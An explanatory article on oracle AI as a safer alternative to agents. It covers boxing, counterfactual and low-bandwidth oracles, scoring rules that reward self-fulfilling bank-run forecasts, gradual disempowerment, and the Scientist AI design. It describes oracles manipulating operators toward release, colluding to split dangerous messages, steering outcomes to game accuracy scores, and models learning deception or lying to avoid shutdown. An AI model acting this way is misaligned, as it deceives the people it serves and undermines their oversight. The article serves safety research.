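# Oracle AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, and whether it would remain a complement to human labour

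## What an oracle AI is and why it is proposed

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. An answer can be a single probability or a thousand-page plan for a power station, but it has an effect only if someone reads it and acts on it. The system does not send messages, run programs on other people's machines or spend money.

Researchers first proposed oracles for safety. People who fear losing control of very capable AI mostly fear systems that act in pursuit of goals. They hope that a system that only answers questions would provide most of the benefit while leaving every action to humans. Another hope is that human work might keep its value alongside an oracle, because someone would still have to act if the machine could only advise. Limiting an AI to answers does not by itself guarantee either outcome.

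### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions, according to the chapter summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, according to *From Superintelligence*, a set of unsigned notes on the book. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, perhaps very long-range goals without waiting for commands.

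Suppose a furniture workshop pays too much for its hinges. The owner asks an oracle who sells the same hinge for less, and it gives her a list of firms with prices and delivery times, perhaps with a draft order. She picks a firm and sends the order herself. A genie told to "order these hinges from a cheaper supplier" would compare the offers, place the order, pay and stop. A sovereign would be in charge of something broader, such as the workshop's profits. Over several months, it might change the hinge supplier, renegotiate the lease and change what the workshop makes, all without being asked.

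Tool AI is a looser and broader label, for AI that people use and direct at each step. Oracles are one kind of tool; a program that ranks suppliers by whichever column the owner clicks on is another. (Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools over agents in 2012, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that this would remove the danger.)

An AI agent now usually means a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. To buy the hinges, an agent would search the web, write to five suppliers, negotiate with the three that reply, place the order and pay with the company card. Such an agent is close to Bostrom's genie. An agent with a standing instruction to keep costs down would be somewhat closer to his sovereign.

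With the oracle, the owner sees the supplier's name before any money moves. Much of the proposed safeguard is this chance to review the order, and its value depends on whether she can judge what she sees. If she sends every draft order unread, she has in practice a genie with a slower last step. The notes on Bostrom's chapter list several advantages of an oracle: its operators can keep it in strict physical confinement, its designers need to convey less about human intentions, and some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful. They add that an oracle could give its operator great power and offers little protection against an operator who uses it foolishly.

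### From confinement to systems without goals

The LessWrong entry *oracle ai* credits Bostrom with the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is an upper limit, and they feared that a system well above it, with flawed goals, would have great power to steer the future. Making such a system safe in general had turned out to be considerably harder than researchers expected, so the proposal was to try to make the problem easier by restricting the system to answering questions.

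The paper discusses physical confinement (known as boxing), the chance that the oracle would manipulate its operators, the choice of questions that are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by steering towards a particular outcome. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Later proposals addressed some of these dangers individually. A counterfactual oracle, for example, is scored only when nobody reads its answer, which is meant to remove any reward for influencing the reader.

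Much of the 2012 discussion is about how to contain a machine that may have aims of its own. The best-known recent proposal starts instead with how the machine is trained. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains observations and reports probabilities. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives separate arguments for the accuracy and the safety of such a predictor.

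The reasons Bengio and colleagues give for avoiding agents are broadly the reasons for wanting any oracle. People cannot state a goal precisely enough to rule out every unwanted reading, and a capable system may find one. Even if the goal is stated perfectly, a system may learn a different one that produces the right behaviour during training but the wrong behaviour afterwards. Nearly any goal also gives an agent some reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help it achieve that goal. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can say how likely the resulting catastrophe is, but they appeal to the precautionary principle of holding back when a harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. This principle supports caution about agents but does not by itself show that an oracle escapes the same problems.

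A Scientist AI has three proposed uses: helping human scientists, helping to design more capable AI safely, and serving as a guardrail around agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and an automatic rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. This use doesn't fit easily with the plain definition of an oracle, because the answer can take effect without anyone reading it. It also assumes that people have built agents anyway.

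### Trained as an oracle, or deployed as one

Current products further blur the distinction between oracles and agents, because the same language model can answer in a chat window or act through tools. The model produces text in both cases, and the surrounding software determines what happens to it. In a chat window, the software shows the text to the user, so the system is effectively an oracle. In an agent product, the software scans the text for commands, such as a web search or a payment, executes them, feeds the results back to the model and prompts it for the next command.

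"Oracle" can describe how a company deploys a system or how it trained the system, and a system can be an oracle in one sense but not the other. A model trained to complete long tasks can only answer questions once its tools are removed, but its training may have left it with a tendency to pursue goals, which it could now do only through what it tells people. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system can learn persuasion and deception by imitating human behaviour or through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Conversely, a model trained only to estimate probabilities becomes the core of an agent if a programmer writes a loop that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to succeed and carries out that action.

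A chat service without tools is an oracle only because of how it is deployed, and its owner can change that with a software update. Commercial incentives favour agents, and Bengio and colleagues describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist systems that plan and act on their own across almost everything people do. A Scientist AI would also be trained to be an oracle, which is a far stronger property but much harder for outsiders to verify.

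### Complements, substitutes and the labour share

Explaining the economic hope for oracle AI requires four terms. Two inputs to production are complements if wider or cheaper use of one raises the value of the other, as cheap flour raises the value of a baker's time, and substitutes if it lowers demand for the other. The marginal product of labour is the output added by one more worker when everything else stays the same. Wages roughly follow it where employers compete for staff. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, land and company shares.

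The workshop has now grown into a large manufacturer with two buyers in its purchasing office. Each buyer renegotiates ten supply contracts a month and saves $1,000 on each. A third buyer would renegotiate ten more, so the marginal product is $10,000 a month. If the firm installs an oracle that finds the best supplier for every part, each buyer can renegotiate twenty contracts a month. The oracle is a complement to the buyers' work because it raises what a third buyer would add to $20,000. If the firm instead installs an agent that renegotiates every contract by itself for the price of the electricity, the agent is a substitute, because a third buyer would add nothing and before long the first two would add nothing either.

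Even at this scale, workers can gain in absolute terms while owners gain much faster. Suppose the firm used to save $20,000 and paid its two buyers a total of $12,000 from that, a labour share of 60 percent. With the oracle, the savings double to $40,000 and the buyers' total pay rises to $16,000. They earn a third more, but their share falls to 40 percent.

The other complication is that the example assumed an endless supply of contracts. If only twenty a month are worth renegotiating, one buyer with an oracle handles them all and the firm can let the other buyer go, even though the oracle never places an order. Whether an answer-only AI complements human labour therefore also depends on how much work there is to do.

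### Why the value of work bears on catastrophe

Falling demand for labour would be a serious matter if it meant nothing worse than lost wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could mean a permanent loss of human control over the future, with no AI ever seizing power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

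1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A treasury that lives on income tax needs taxpayers in work. An army needs soldiers who will obey.
2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply gives each firm and each ministry a reason to hand the work over. Those that hold back lose ground to rivals that don't.
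3. As a system's need for people falls, so does its reason to look after them. Rentier states, which live off a resource such as oil and have less need to tax their citizens' work, give some idea of how a government behaves when it can pay its way without the public.
4. The losses reinforce one another. People with little economic weight have less say over laws, and laws written without them speed up the next round of replacement. Culture shifts as well, once AI systems produce most of it and a society no longer needs its members to be productive in order to survive.
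5. The deliberate controls weaken along with the rest, until people no longer have the means to reverse the process.

Complementarity matters to people who study catastrophic risk because people whose work an institution needs have leverage over it that does not depend on its goodwill. Even quite brutal governments have usually had to keep most of their subjects alive and working.

The main reply, made in the post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that people would still own the capital even if they stopped earning wages. Its author calls the post very rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, anyone can run more copies of them, and competition among the copies should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, which leaves them nothing to save. If they somehow earn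 more than that, governments can tax it. So economic power would concentrate in a small number of human hands, which is bad but different from everybody losing power. On politics, the post argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would, with truthful AI advisers, see their own loss of control coming and could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that a world in which AI does what its makers intend and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims depart from what people want.

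That reply is strong against the claim that everyone loses, but it relies heavily on property rights, which protect people only as far as a state will enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a person who lives on dividends or a state benefit, and whose labour nobody wants, cannot, and she depends on the state when it needs her least. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, drew a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but still mostly missed the new wealth, and with kings, who ended up as figureheads. The comparison is only partly apt, because the English crown lost much of its power through civil war and deposition rather than through a quiet drift.

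Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that the decline would be quiet. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and they count only the feedback that makes things worse. Real societies interpret events, organise and push back, sometimes well before a feared event because they expect it. This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement over how serious the risk is and leaves open what anyone could do about it.

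Both sides of this dispute accept that most people could lose their influence once their work has no value, but they disagree about whether the owners and rulers would lose theirs too. On either view, an AI that left people with necessary work to do would help. It is unclear whether an oracle would. Kulveit and colleagues also describe politicians who formally make the decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what the existing law is. A system that only answers questions could do all of this.

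The case for building oracles instead of agents therefore depends on three questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether an oracle is safer, given that its answers can themselves influence people. The second is whether it is economically useful enough that firms and governments would give up what agents could add. The third is whether it would keep human work valuable or only keep a human in place to approve its recommendations.

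## How scoring an oracle for accuracy can reward manipulation

Developers usually train a predictor by scoring its answers against what later happened. For most questions this rewards honesty, because the answer does not affect the event. A weather forecast, for example, does not change whether it rains tomorrow. The problem arises when people act on the answer, because it then becomes one of the causes of the event.

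Researchers in machine learning call this performative prediction. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of stock-price forecasts that change how people trade, and claims that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. That is a little too broad, since many forecasts about people are never read, but an oracle's answers are meant to be read. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds inflation forecasts, which change what consumers buy, and crime forecasts, which change where the police go.

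### A bank that fails because of the forecast

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month and prints the answer. If the answer is "safe", depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5 percent. If the answer is "will fail", they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99 percent. The developers give the oracle 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

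The answer "safe" is correct 95 times in 100, so its expected score is 0.95, while "will fail" has an expected score of 0.99. An oracle that picks the answer with the highest expected score will therefore predict failure, and its prediction will cause the failure.

This self-fulfilling prediction is the more accurate of the two answers. An auditor who compared the oracle's answers with events would find it right 99 times in 100 and might well recommend it to other newspapers. The extra 0.04 points are enough to produce this result, even if the oracle isn't hostile to banks and has no plan to escape human control.

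If the announcement caused the bank to fail only 90 percent of the time, answering "safe" would score better, and the oracle would help keep the bank open. The scoring therefore favours whichever outcome, good or bad, an answer can make most certain. Hudson gives the extreme example that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

### The same incentive with probabilities

An obvious reply is that yes-or-no answers are crude and the oracle should report probabilities. A common way to score these is the Brier loss, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected loss has two parts, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts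 and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write as:

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The left-hand part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The right-hand part measures how uncertain the event is, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. As long as the forecast has no effect on p, the only way to reduce the loss is to report f = p. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report always does best under it. But if the forecast can move p, the forecaster can also reduce its loss by making the event less uncertain.

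A forecast is self-consistent if the event has the forecast probability once people have heard the forecast. The left-hand part of the loss is then zero, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If forecasts of a 5 percent and a 99 percent chance that the bank fails are both self-consistent, their expected losses are 0.0475 and 0.0099. Both forecasts are honest, but the 99 percent forecast, which ruins the bank, has about a fifth of the expected loss of the other.

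Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a general version of this. Under any strictly proper rule, meaning one where the honest report is the single best report for events it can't influence, a self-consistent forecast that lies between other self-consistent forecasts never scores best. Their own example is also a bank. A newspaper prints a forecast f, and the chance of a run on the bank becomes

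f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent, with expected Brier losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the calm forecast and the alarming one tie. The formula also allows forecasts that are not self-consistent, and some of them score better. A forecast of 100 percent produces a run with probability 94.6 percent and has an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The best-scoring forecast here therefore overstates the danger of a run and also causes most of it.

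Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at the very edge of the range. A small departure from honesty adds little to the loss through inaccuracy, and can reduce it much more by making the outcome more certain. If the newspaper's oracle raises its honest forecast of 90 percent to 91, the inaccuracy adds about 0.00001 to its loss, while the greater certainty of a run reduces it by about 0.005.

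In a simulation of 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. The forecast's influence on the true probabilities was always linear in these worlds, so the result gives only a rough idea of how large the errors might be.

A better scoring rule helps only when a question has two outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts move events. For such questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes. These rules penalise the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might predict well when the probability is near two thirds and badly when it is near one half. They also still favour one self-consistent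 forecast over another. For questions with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

The other approach keeps the scoring rule and changes which answers count. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs of this general sort. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it always gives the answer that brings it the most reward, and at least one possible answer would trick or persuade its users into releasing it.

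Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The oracle receives a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and produces an answer o.
2. A random device decides, with a small fixed probability, whether to hide the answer. This event is called an erasure, or E.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what F turns out to be, and rewards the oracle with S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
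4. If E does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and is switched off. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer. In every case that earns a reward, the answer had no readers and so could not have changed F.

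To rerun the bank example, suppose the bank has an 8 percent chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing, and the chance of an erasure is 1 percent.

| Answer | Bank fails if people read it | Bank fails if nobody reads it | Expected score, ordinary oracle | Expected score, counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 5% | 8% | 0.95 | 0.01 × 0.92 = 0.0092 |
| "Will fail" | 99% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008 |

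The panic that made "will fail" accurate now happens only in the 99 percent of cases where the oracle scores nothing, so the oracle answers "safe". The chance of erasure doesn't affect this choice, because it reduces both answers' expected scores by the same factor.

The design removes the reward for causing a run, but the answer still influences depositors. Suppose the bank would have a 60 percent chance of failing if the newspaper printed nothing. "Will fail" is then the better answer for a counterfactual oracle too. When the newspaper prints that answer, the chance of failure rises to 99 percent.

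The protection also has drawbacks. With a 1 percent chance of erasure, 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scored examples to learn from, and users lose the answers to those questions. A higher chance speeds up learning, but users lose more answers.

Another drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so the answer can be wrong once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its underlying profit if nobody saw the prediction, but if the prediction was public, it made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error on unseen predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because the real profits were still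 30 percent above the forecast.

An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer suits some questions better than others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. An engineer who asks how badly a town will flood if nobody gets a warning wants this kind of prediction. But a finance ministry that wants next year's tax revenue, allowing for how firms will react to the published forecast, would get the wrong number. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so users wouldn't lose any. The forecasts would presumably depend heavily on how well that model describes a world without those answers.

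The automated scorer also needs a way to check the answer without anyone having read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. This is manageable for a drug trial that was going ahead anyway, but much harder for more ambitious uses, such as designing a power station, because people can't build from plans they aren't allowed to read. The scorer itself must be impossible to manipulate, or the reward depends on the answer again.

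Finally, using several oracles can undo the protection. The newspaper might put its question to ten counterfactual oracles, each with its own chance of erasure, and print whichever answers survive. If nine oracles answer "will fail" and the newspaper prints their answers, the bank collapses, and the tenth oracle's erased answer of "will fail" earns full marks. Every oracle can therefore do well by predicting a panic that the others cause. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, though a newspaper that has just lost its answer may be tempted to ask again.

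### An oracle that can only choose from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the possible answers. The designers write a list of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". In a looser version, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. Short answers are safer because they have no room for something like a clever argument for connecting the oracle to the internet.

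The list also helps define the question. If it contains the companies on a stock exchange, the developers can rank them by how their shares perform over the next week and reward the oracle according to the rank of its pick, from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

The reward must cover only a single episode, meaning one question, its answer and the outcome. If the oracle's reward also depended on later questions, it could gain by giving answers that were each harmless but together spelled out something dangerous. Even yes-or-no answers could do this, since a long enough series of them can encode a whole book.

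This restriction doesn't solve the problem in the bank example. "Safe" and "will fail" are both short, both would be on anyone's list, and people read whichever one the oracle picks, so "will fail" still scores 0.99. Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by restricting the questions to those that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bank question fails this test because the bank survives 92 percent of the time if the oracle stays silent, which makes "safe" the best answer, but "will fail" becomes the best answer once the oracle is allowed to speak. Applying the test requires knowing in advance how people would react to each answer, which is not always much easier than answering the original question.

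Some questions also need a comparison before the oracle can be scored. Suppose a foundation asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, then funds the one the oracle picks. That project's success would show very little without another project to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick did, though the foundation then has to pay for both projects to score the answer.

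Cooperation between oracles is also a danger. Designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, might split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, asking one for the first half of the answer and the other for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to score the first oracle's half and shut that oracle down before starting the second, but this only works for questions whose parts people can check separately.

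### Asking what would follow from each choice

Later work tries to avoid the problem by asking for conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. If the forecast is high, officials impose social distancing and there are few cases. If it is low, they do nothing and there are many. No single number can be correct, but a conditional forecast can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This removes the self-fulfilling element as long as the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

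Scoring conditional forecasts for accuracy rewards another kind of manipulation. Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010), that can be illustrated with a clinic. Treatment A works for 50 percent of patients and treatment B for 25 percent, and the clinic uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, the clinic chooses A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the oracle reports 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B, the clinic chooses B. The expected loss drops to about 0.19 because B's outcomes are easier to predict, but half as many patients recover. The forecast for B is accurate, and the false forecast for A goes undetected because no patient receives A.

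Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the Brier loss. Essentially no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct conditional forecasts when the forecasts can influence the choice at all. They offer two solutions, each of which requires something extra.

One option is to reward the oracle based on how well the decision-maker fares, perhaps with a small bonus for accuracy. This oracle gains by steering the clinic towards A. But the developers now have to state what a good outcome is, and they are rewarding the system for bringing it about. Goals are hard to state precisely, which was a main reason for avoiding agents, so this option gives up much of the oracle's advantage.

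The other approach is to stop rewarding predictability. The developers collect several comparable cases, estimate how uncertain the event was, and subtract this from the loss, which leaves only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Every honest forecast then has an expected loss of zero. In the bank example, self-consistent forecasts of 5 percent and 99 percent would score equally, so the oracle would have no reason to cause the failure or to avoid it. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each choice that people actually make, so it works much better for predicting loan defaults than wars.

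Hudson's remedy is competition between oracles. Each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If two oracles both push the clinic towards treatment B, their accuracy rises by the same amount, so neither gains. The clinic also agrees to judge each treatment by its most favourable forecast. If one oracle claims that A works for only 20 percent of patients and the other honestly reports 50, the clinic uses A and the honest oracle scores higher. Hudson proves that when neither oracle can improve its score by changing its forecasts, the clinic always ends up with the better treatment. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than just removing the reward for it.

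The main theorem assumes that every oracle has access to the true probabilities. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, and then neither copy's predictions would reveal the other's errors.

### What training rewards and what a model learns

These results all concern the answer that earns the best score, but whether a trained model would give that answer depends partly on how it is trained.

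Most predictors learn from records of the past. Training shows the model a question whose outcome is already known, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error. The model's answer can't change whether a bank survived 2008, so the model can reduce its error only by matching the record. If the developers instead publish the model's live forecasts and reward the ones that come true, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause the failure, and training would then strengthen whatever produced that forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* turns this distinction into a design requirement called consequence invariance, under which training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

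Oesterheld and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, in which developers publish a forecast, record what happened, retrain the model on the result and repeat. Each round of training treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so the model is never rewarded for influencing them. Under suitable conditions this process settles on a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on the initial forecast. With their bank formula, an initial forecast of 30 percent leads to a run 25 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 25 percent, and the forecasts eventually fall to 10 percent. An initial forecast of 70 percent leads to a run 72 percent of the time, and the forecasts rise to 90 percent. The public then keeps getting an alarming forecast that proves accurate, even though the training never rewarded the model for making alarming forecasts.

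A reward for manipulation has no effect if the model never tries a manipulative answer during training, and a model may not be able to work out how depositors would respond. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle always finds the answer with the highest reward. This assumption also helps their own design, because an oracle that pursues exactly the reward they wrote down would ignore the 99 percent of cases that carry no reward.

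A real model might learn a slightly different goal from the intended one. Suppose developers train a counterfactual oracle mostly on questions about the weather, where reading the answer changes nothing. A model that aims to be right when nobody reads its answer would then score the same as one that aims to be right whether or not anyone reads it. If both were asked about the bank, the second would have a reason to answer "will fail". Scored questions about banks would correct it, but this design provides few scored questions.

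Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to steer events without being directly rewarded for it. The model might compare possible answers internally and choose the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. A model trained only on historical records might keep maximising its accuracy after deployment, when it can detect that its answers now affect the outcome. Future models might also be trained by some method other than a series of small adjustments.

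Selection between models could have the same effect, even if no single model has a goal. Suppose ten companies sell newspapers oracles trained only on old records, and one oracle happens to be more alarmist than the rest. Its predictions of bank failures come true 99 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the others. An editor who renews the contract for the oracle with the best track record will keep the alarmist one.

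## How the Scientist AI design tries to predict without goals

A predictor that learns only from old records gains nothing by causing a bank run, but it could still pick up goals in other ways, such as by imitating people who have them. The Scientist AI design aims to prevent that too. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a research plan without equations. The work continues at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that puts safety ahead of commercial aims, as Bengio explained in *Introducing LawZero*. In July 2026, researchers from LawZero and several universities published a formal argument for the design's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

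### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the means of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (behaviour that serves a motive). They argue that agency is dangerous only when all three are present. A thermostat, for example, has a goal and a switch but too little intelligence to be dangerous. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has very few affordances and should have no goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* adds that each ingredient is a matter of degree, so the design makes a system less agentic, though no sharp line separates agents from non-agents.

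A Scientist AI's only remaining way to affect the world is through its answers. A chatbot can answer a question in countless ways, and one with a goal could choose the wording that serves that goal. A Scientist AI returns a probability, and only one probability is correct given its data and starting assumptions. If training succeeded completely, the system would have no choice about what to answer. It would also keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across many answers. But real training doesn't fully reach the correct probabilities, and most of the 2026 argument concerns what could go wrong because of the remaining errors.

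### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the observations, each a set of causes and effects written as statements that are true or false. It also gives each theory a probability given the evidence, known as a Bayesian posterior. The inference machine combines the theories into one answer to a question.

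Suppose a grower's tomato plants are wilting, and the world model finds three theories: a fungus (60 percent), dry soil (30 percent) and a build-up of salt (10 percent). The grower asks whether the plants will recover if she waters them twice a day. Recovery has a 10 percent chance if the cause is the fungus, 90 percent if it is dry soil and 40 percent if it is salt. The inference machine's answer is

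0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.37

A system that used only the most likely theory would have answered 10 percent. Keeping the less likely theories matters more when the stakes are high. If a theory with a weight of 10 percent implies that a new pesticide will poison the town's water, the system's answer should reflect that risk.

Nobody can add up every theory for a realistic question, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the sum, partly from artificial examples from the world model. More computing power should bring it closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which current AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

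For scientific research, the same probabilities can help choose experiments. The grower learns most from a test for which the theories predict different results, such as examining a leaf for fungus. She can find that test by comparing the predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that science therefore doesn't need agents that learn by trial and error. They consider agents particularly dangerous for designing more capable AI, presumably because an agent with a hidden goal could build that goal into its successor. Of the three proposed uses, the 2026 paper covers the guardrail in the most detail.

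### Where unintended goals could come from

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls the underlying danger implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's output. The paper traces this behaviour to two standard steps in training language models.

In the first step, a model learns to imitate human text. People write with purposes, so the model also learns to imitate those purposes. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a prompt evokes a particular kind of person, and the model writes what such a person would write. Some of those people would lie to avoid being switched off. The second step, training on human ratings, rewards a model for the effect its answers have on the rater, and one result is flattery. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes such a model as one that "cares"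 about the consequences of its answers, in the minimal sense that they influence what it says.

To avoid both problems, the Scientist AI changes the data as well as the training.

### Treating a claim as evidence

Before training, an automated process rewrites every item in the data as a statement that is definitely true or false. It records direct measurements, the results of running code and mathematical proofs as facts. It records everything else as a "communication act", a statement that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. For example, "Red is the best colour" can't be true or false in any agreed sense, so the process rewrites it as "Anna said that red is the best colour".

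The paper's example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The data would contain the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself is a separate, unobserved statement, which should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

A less obvious case shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose 2 percent of banks in some region are insolvent, and a blogger writes that a certain bank is one of them. His record suggests that he makes this accusation against 60 percent of insolvent banks and 10 percent of sound ones. The probability that the bank is insolvent is then

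(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.11

The probability rises to 42 percent if a second blogger with the same record makes the same accusation independently, but stays at 11 percent if he copied the first, however many others copy it. A model that imitates text is not protected against repetition in this way, because a hundred copies of the accusation make it a more typical thing to write.

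To make the predictor reason this way, the design requires training to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data record that someone claimed X. The predictor must then estimate the probability that X is true. One fact can explain many records. If a compound is toxic, for example, that explains the laboratory notes, the safety warning and the newspaper story about it. According to the paper, being able to explain many records with one fact should push the predictor towards working out what is true and away from memorising what people say.

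That expectation is an assumption, and the paper presents it as one. In politics or business strategy, nearly all the evidence is what people have said, so the predictor has few direct facts to learn from. It would have to apply the meaning of "is true" that it learned from chemistry and mathematics. If it instead learned that "X is true" means roughly "well-informed people would say X", it would answer most questions well but give bad answers wherever well-informed people are wrong.

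### Training that ignores what the answers bring about

Consequence invariance means that the predictor is trained only on how well it matches a fixed set of data. If a published forecast leads to a bank run, developers may add the bank run to a later model's data as an ordinary record, but they must not use it to correct or reward the current model.

The rule also applies when developers choose which version of a model to release. They usually save several versions during training and release the best. Under the rule, they may compare the versions only on the fixed data, which would prevent them from favouring an alarmist version because its alarms came true. A newspaper editor choosing between suppliers could still favour an alarmist model for that reason.

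The paper also states the requirement mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it changes the predictor in the same way after two futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely are swapped everywhere. For example, the two futures could be a coin landing heads or tails next year. A training process that rewarded predictors for making the coin land heads would fail, because after the swap it would have to reward tails.

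In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the direction. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between up and down can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist in the world. A bank's failure and its survival are not equally likely, so simply swapping them doesn't qualify, and the mathematical version constrains forecasts about the bank less than the plain rule does. The paper acknowledges that the mathematical requirement is strong and hard to test from a model's answers, and it leaves the exact relation between the two versions to future work.

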